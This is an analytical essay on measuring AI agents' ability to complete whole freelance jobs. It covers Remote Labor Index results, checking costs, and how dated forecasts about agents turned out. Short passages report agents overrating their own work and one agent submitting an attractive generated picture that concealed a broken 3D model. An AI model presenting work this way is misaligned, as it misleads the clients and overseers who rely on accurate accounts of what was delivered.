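METR's time horizons mostly describe software tasks that a program can score. The makers of the early agents made a broader promise, that a customer could hand over a whole job and get finished work back. The Remote Labor Index tests that promise most closely because it gives agents jobs that freelancers have already done. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of these jobs in October 2025, and the best result had risen to 41.3% by November 2026.

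### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, the site where Cognition said Devin had completed real jobs. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each, added some projects from elsewhere, and rejected more than half of what they collected. The remaining 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 fields and are together worth $143,991. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $600.

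Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files, and the professional's finished work. In one, the client supplies a voice recording and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The agent gets the brief and the files but cannot ask questions. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

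Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so judges assess each result as a whole. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, reports that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, with three of them voting on each project. Nearly all the early work failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

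Human freelancers score 100% on the index by definition, because their work sets the standard. They also chose which past work to sell, and probably left out their worst. Real clients sometimes receive late or poor work, so freelancers' true success rate must be lower than 100%, but nobody has measured it on these projects.

### From six projects to 99

The table combines results from the leaderboard with the scores Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

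| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
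| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, scored 1.25%, or three projects. Differences of a few projects, such as the one-project gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, may be due to chance. Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

Sources give two success rates for Fable 5. Clark (2026), in the 6 July newsletter *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety and the leaderboard now give 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the higher figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had results for the rest. That figure represents 35 successes, which would be 14.6% of the full set if Fable 5 had failed all the other projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in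 *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the Center said the 22 missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty.

Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. The testers probably then ran the missing projects, since three more successes would bring the total to 38 out of 240, or 15.8%.

### How much of the rise came from better scaffolds?

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents tested had one hour per project, a $30 spending limit and little of the software they needed. The test's developers later gave Claude Opus 4.5 more software and much more time, but it still completed only nine projects. More time and software alone evidently did little for the models of that period.

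The July tests in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* went further. The models worked in Claude Code and Codex CLI, scaffolds that programmers use every day, with an added tool for operating a screen. They had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, if a project needed one, a powerful graphics processor. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output costs more. The testers also added a second agent as a critic. It opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and returned the work for changes until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center says the critic improved results but does not say by how much.

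No published test has run the same model under both sets of conditions. The nearest comparison is between Claude Opus 4.6, which had ten successes under the older conditions, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had 20 under the newer ones. If the two models were equally good, the new conditions would have doubled the score. Fable 5 would then have scored about 8% under the old conditions, still triple the original record, and about 8 of the 13 points gained since October 2025 would be due to the scaffold and budget. Opus 4.8 was probably the better model, in which case these figures overstate the effect of the new conditions.

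Changed conditions are a less likely explanation for the jump in November. Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5 had in July, so the November test was probably not much easier. If Fable 5.1 and 5.2 worked under the same conditions, the increase from 43 projects to 99 came from the model. Anthropic published the comparison with GPT-6 Astra itself, and its product page leaves the details of the method to a separate document. A rival's model could do better in a scaffold chosen by its own maker.

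Whether the model or the scaffold improved matters for judging the early agents. If scaffolds explained most of the rise, companies could have built much better products on the models they already had. Customers have little reason to care about the difference, because the two are sold together.

### Why the score cannot keep doubling

The best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled four times in the 13 months from October 2025, or about once every 3.2 months. The index stops at 100%, so its scores can't keep doubling the way METR's time horizon can, since a task can always be longer. At the same pace, the best score would reach 83% around February 2027, and doubling again by June would require a score of 165%.

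The same progress looks much slower when measured by failures. The share of projects that the best agent fails has fallen from 97.5% to 58.7%, so it has not yet halved.

The odds, or the number of successes divided by the number of failures, are a more suitable measure because they can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%. They rose about 27-fold, from 6/234 to 99/141. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would be about 61% in February 2027 instead of 83%. Even this extrapolation may not hold, because the remaining projects may be harder than the ones that agents have already completed, and judges may never accept every result.

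The starting success rate is also uncertain, because six successes in 240 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. That range alone would put the past doubling time between 2.5 and 4.4 months. The trend is far from smooth, since just over half of the total rise came with one model, Fable 5.2.

### Which projects still fail

Scale Labs sorted the first agents' failures by cause, and some projects failed in more than one way. In 45.6% of failures, the work looked amateurish or even childlike. In 35.7%, it was incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too early. Another 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertising images, report writing, and data retrieval.

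By July 2026 the work looked much better but still had serious faults on closer inspection. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 made a far better ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety judged that none of the three Fable 5 results it displayed would pass as finished work.

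On the index, agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, so project length does not explain these failures. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, agents do worse as tasks get longer. The models of July 2026 could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which can be quick work for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours.

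Agents do worst when they have to judge a result by eye or ear and correct it in professional software. Running a program and looking for errors helps an agent check its code, but a 3D model of a ring can open without errors and still be ugly. The Center also found that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically.

The software available to the agents may have worsened their results. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux computers used in the test, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Some early agents also relied on a separate video generator that often garbled written text, which they could not fix by planning better.

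Fable 5.2 still failed 141 of the projects. Anthropic calls it the company's best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, which make up much of the index, so many of its additional successes were probably in these fields. Better image understanding may have helped, since Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a chart-reading test, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and completed only half as many freelance projects, so good image understanding alone is not enough to match Fable 5.2's results.

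### How typical are these projects?

The judges view everything in a web browser, which is why the index contains so much design, video and audio. Agents are much better at producing documents. In February 2026, when the best score on the index was about 4%, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing for 44 occupations. The GDPval tasks were shorter, averaging about seven hours, and experts had written them for the test. Even so, the 4% score was a poor guide for a company that mainly needs reports.

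In other ways the index is easier than ordinary work. Its developers excluded projects that require talking to the client, and they supplied all the necessary information in advance. An employee often has to find out what a manager wants, search through old files, and change direction halfway. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with very high scores would assist with separate tasks rather than replace whole jobs.

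Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. This score gives partial credit, so, as with OSWorld 2.0, much of the work may be unusable. Hong (2026) then tested the newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Eleven tasks from one research organisation is a small sample, but the people judging the work knew exactly what they needed.

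Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a wider range, with 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry, all with verifiable results. The best agent, using Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of them. This is close to the 41.3% on the index, although the tasks and grading differ. On both tests, the best agents of late 2026 complete a large minority of professional jobs from start to finish.

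### Does the work survive inspection?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opened both versions and decided whether a client would accept the work. The center adjusted this judge to match the human acceptance rate for four earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
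|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the AI judge accepted about 43 projects and people accepted 15, so people rejected at least 28 (65%) of the projects the judge accepted. A business that relied on such a judge would have paid mostly for bad work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. It failed at deciding whether individual projects were acceptable because checking a 3D model requires the same software skills that agents lack when making one.

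Automatic tests can also overstate how much of agents' code is usable. METR had maintainers review agents' code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Cognition reported Devin's 13.86%. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. A change can fix the reported fault and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or break something that the tests don't cover. METR cautioned that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their code after feedback, whereas a human programmer would.

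Evidence from a working company is more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

These results are compatible because METR measured what agents produced alone, while the firm's developers could choose which jobs to give to AI and correct the code before merging it. Reverts are a crude measure of quality, since a team may repair a faulty change or live with it, but they should have risen if the extra code had been mostly bad. Because management had set a target for output, some developers may have split their work into smaller pull requests. As with Devin's rising number of merged requests, the count does not measure how much human time went into each one.

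### What checking costs

A customer who cannot tell good results from bad has to check all of them. As with Devin, the agent then saves time only if explaining and checking take less time than its successes save. For a job of *H* hours, a success rate of *p*, and *c* hours of explaining and checking, the average saving is

*pH* − *c* hours.

The median project on the index takes 11.5 hours. An agent with a 2.5% success rate is worth using on it only if explaining the project and checking the result take less than 17 minutes. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit is about 4 hours and 45 minutes. Agents have therefore gone from almost useless to potentially useful for this kind of work, though they still fail more often than they succeed.

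Much depends on how long a check takes. The next table gives the share of working time saved.

| Agent's success rate | Checking takes 5% of the job's time | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 36% | 16% | −9% |
| 70% | 65% | 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| 100% | 95% | 75% | 50% |

If checking a job takes half as long as doing it, and the user redoes the failures, an agent that is right nine times in ten cuts the user's working time by only 40%. Even a perfect agent saves only half if the user has to check everything. A client can judge a logo in seconds, but checking a market report with 200 figures may mean tracing each one to its source. The faked bathroom picture was especially hard to check because it would have passed a quick look, and the problem became visible only when someone opened the 3D model.

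The formula is too pessimistic when a person can repair a failed result instead of starting again, and too optimistic when the check misses errors. Checking is also harder for clients than for the index's judges, who can compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version.

The cost of each acceptable result includes money spent on failed attempts. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with a median price of $200 for the professionals. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished below the limit. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings called autoflation, which counts the cheaper of the human and AI versions for each project the AI completes successfully, and the human version for the rest. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking, so a client could save that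 much only by knowing in advance which projects the agent would complete.

Higher reliability saves the most time when it lets people stop checking everything. It makes sense to skip a check that costs more than the expected loss from an error. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and each error costs $100 to fix, a check is worth at most $1, or about two minutes of work at $30 an hour. If each error costs $100,000, a check is worth up to $1,000, and a careful customer would still have someone check every result.

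## How did dated forecasts about agents turn out?

Agents still fail most freelance projects, but far fewer than they did a year ago. Whether this is disappointing depends on what people expected. Launch promises are a poor record of those expectations because sellers make them to attract customers, often without giving a date or a success rate. For example, AutoGPT's developers promised in its documentation that it would achieve whatever goal a user set, but gave neither. Forecasters name a result and a date, so other people can check their forecasts later.

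In April 2023, soon after AutoGPT's release, Latent Space noted that an early study of GPT-4 had identified planning as a notable weakness, so agents would probably need better models before they could plan reliably. It predicted that people would hand more and more control to agents over the next decade, and would trust one person with many agents only in the decade after that. This timeline now looks too slow, since Cotra reported that people were already experimenting with teams of agents by February 2026.

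Promises can shape expectations whatever researchers think, which is a good reason to hold sellers responsible for them. Investors were discussing a $2 billion valuation for Cognition within three weeks of Devin's launch, before most outsiders could try the product. When OpenAI's chief executive wrote about agents joining the workforce, Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) described companies as excited and workers as anxious. But sellers' promises don't measure informed opinion, and an agent that fell short of its advertising may still have improved faster than researchers expected.

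### Few forecasts, mostly from one circle

Only about a dozen forecasts about agents are prominent and specific enough to discuss, far too few to show who forecasts best. The forecasts by Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy are well known because journalists and bloggers kept quoting them, and people tend to quote striking claims. The numerical forecasts cover only the few benchmarks for which somebody published a prediction and somebody else later measured the result.

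The numerical forecasts also come largely from people who expect fast progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and helped run yearly surveys with the website AI Digest. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people answered the survey for 2025, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this later.

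### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

On 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. His company, OpenAI, launched its agent Operator 17 days later, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. Because he wrote "may", the forecast could not strictly be wrong. He also did not say how many companies would have to change, or by how much.

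OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, made a more definite forecast, which Newport quotes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Weil said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT began "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. ChatGPT agent could attempt such tasks from July, but it struggled to attract users, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

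Altman's forecast came closest to being right in programming. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But sales do not show that customers produced more. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial by METR, which timed experienced open-source developers and found that they took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. It also cites a survey, covering later tools, in which Anthropic's technical staff typically reported doubling their coding output, but these were the impressions of people who work for the company that makes the tools.

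Outside programming, there was little sign of agents doing whole jobs. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Whether Altman's forecast was right depends on whether a few agents helping programmers count as joining the workforce, or whether agents had to do employees' work in many occupations. Altman had said in June that 2025 had brought agents that could "do real cognitive work".

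A month after the January forecast, Altman described a much more modest agent. He said it would eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He gave no date. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish about half of the software tasks that take an expert a work week, which roughly fits his description.

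#### Marcus on unreliable agents

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known sceptical forecast on 1 January 2025, in *Review of past predictions*. He predicted with high confidence that companies would endlessly hype agents that year, but that the agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".

Marcus's forecast was largely right. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 80% success only on software tasks that take an expert up to about 25 minutes. Even the AI Futures Project, which expected much faster progress than Marcus, had predicted that agents would be unreliable in practice. It later judged that prediction broadly accurate, though it said coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it had expected.

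Marcus's forecast set no threshold for "reliable" and did not define "narrow". Programming is a large profession, so the success of coding agents fits poorly under an exception for very narrow uses. Marcus both made and judged the forecast, reviewing it in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025) with five months of the year left. At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Some of these were very safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue. The list for 2026 made no prediction about agents.

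The forecasts by Altman and Marcus could both be right. Agents could change some companies' output and still be far from reliable, because a company can gain from a coding agent that makes mistakes if its programmers check the code.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. Karpathy replied that the industry was over-predicting. He thought of an agent as something like an employee or intern, and said existing agents could not fill that role because they were not intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, could not use a computer well, and did not remember what people told them. He said fixing all of this would take about ten years.

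Karpathy called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and used them daily. Willison (2025) wrote in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day before hearing the interview, and pointed out that Karpathy was using a different definition. Agents had arrived by Willison's definition, a model running tools in a loop, but not by Karpathy's.

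Karpathy acknowledged that his ten-year estimate was intuitive, based on about 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed or fail. That experience included working at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough. The agent pressed keys and clicked almost at random, and succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

Karpathy's forecast runs to around 2035, so nobody can judge it yet. One of the gaps, computer use, has narrowed quickly. The best score on OSWorld rose from about 70% when he spoke to 90% by August 2026, though agents still finished fewer than half of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can learn a job over weeks, as an intern would, because each task starts afresh. If that kind of learning turns out to be much harder than the other problems, Karpathy could be right about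 the decade even though computer use improved within a year.

### AI 2027 and the 2025 survey

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress to superhuman systems in 2027. Its first chapter, "Stumbling Agents", forecasts scores for mid 2025 of 65% on OSWorld, where the record at publication was about 38%, held by Operator's model, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems from the benchmark on which Cognition first tested Devin. One of the scenario's authors later explained, in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), that "mid 2025" meant the end of August.

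The table sets these forecasts beside the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Due | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, OSWorld | End of August 2025 | 65% | 45.2% in mid-July, 61.4% on 29 September, 69.9% on 3 October |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified | End of August 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey, OSWorld | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |

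AI 2027 predicted that agents would pass 65% on OSWorld within 150 days of its publication. They took 183 days, about five weeks longer, so progress ran at about 82% of the predicted pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the forecast accurate "if a tad late". Several readers objected that a miss of a month or more is large for a forecast made only five months ahead.

They also objected that the forecast named the original OSWorld, while the autumn scores came from the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% with the revision, but the score of Operator's model fell from 38% to 31%, so nobody can confidently convert the autumn scores to the original scale. The 69.9% also came from a scaffold that made ten attempts at each task and chose the best, which costs much more to run than a single attempt.

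The coding forecast was clearly wrong. The AI Futures Project says the best score was 72% when it made the forecast. It expected a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5. The survey's coding forecast was also too high. Its median was 88%, slightly more than the 87% of problems that the models Epoch AI had tested could solve between them. On OSWorld, however, the survey's forecast was more than 12 points too low.

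The AI Futures Project estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. This estimate also covers forecasts of money and computing power. The forecasters had said that they were highly uncertain and that the scenario was faster than their median expectation. They may still forecast better than most. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three staff members who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st among more than 400 people in the 2025 survey, although staff who did badly could have stayed anonymous.

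The survey's largest error about business was an underestimate of revenue, unlike its coding forecast, which was too high. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Much of this money came from chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about agents, but the respondents, who were unusually hopeful about AI, still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

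### The market on freelance work

On Manifold, a website where people bet play money, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* asks for the highest score by 31 December 2026. In early February, when the best agent completed about 4% of the projects, the market gave these probabilities:

| Best score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
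| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The traders expected a very large improvement, with a median of about 30%. In November, Anthropic published a result of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in a range the traders had given an 11% chance. They had given a score of at least 40% about a one-in-three chance, so the result was a moderate surprise and does not show that their probabilities were wrong. The market was also small, apparently with only 20 traders.

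The bet is still open, and a stronger agent could appear in December. The rules count only official results from the index's developers and exclude agents that cost more than having humans do the work. If Fable 5.2's result did not qualify and the next-best score of 21.3% did, the outcome would fall in the range traders thought most likely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, one of the few people who run these forecasts, has the final decision.

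### Would growth in time horizons slow?

Early in 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong predicted that METR's time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. The writer argued that developers had recently gained a lot by rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning. They could afford this while such training was a small part of their budgets, but could not keep multiplying it so fast once it became a large part. The writer said growth might instead speed up if AI began to help much more with research.

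The results so far do not support a slowdown in 2026. The horizon grew from 12 hours to about 40 in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. At the slower pace, it would have reached only 24. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests faster growth too.

But two models are weak evidence about a growth rate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and if its true horizon was 20 hours, reaching 40 hours in seven months would match the slower pace of one doubling every seven months. The part of the forecast about 2027 is untested. In early March, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 5% chance to a doubling time of more than seven months. That market will also close at the end of December.

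Other forecasts for 2026 soon proved too cautious. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. The new estimate may prove too high, because doubling every four months from 40 hours in September would give only about 70 hours by the end of December. The last official figure may also lag behind the best models, because METR lacks the capacity to test every release.

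A panel of specialists made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked respondents to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it would reach eight hours by about October 2026.
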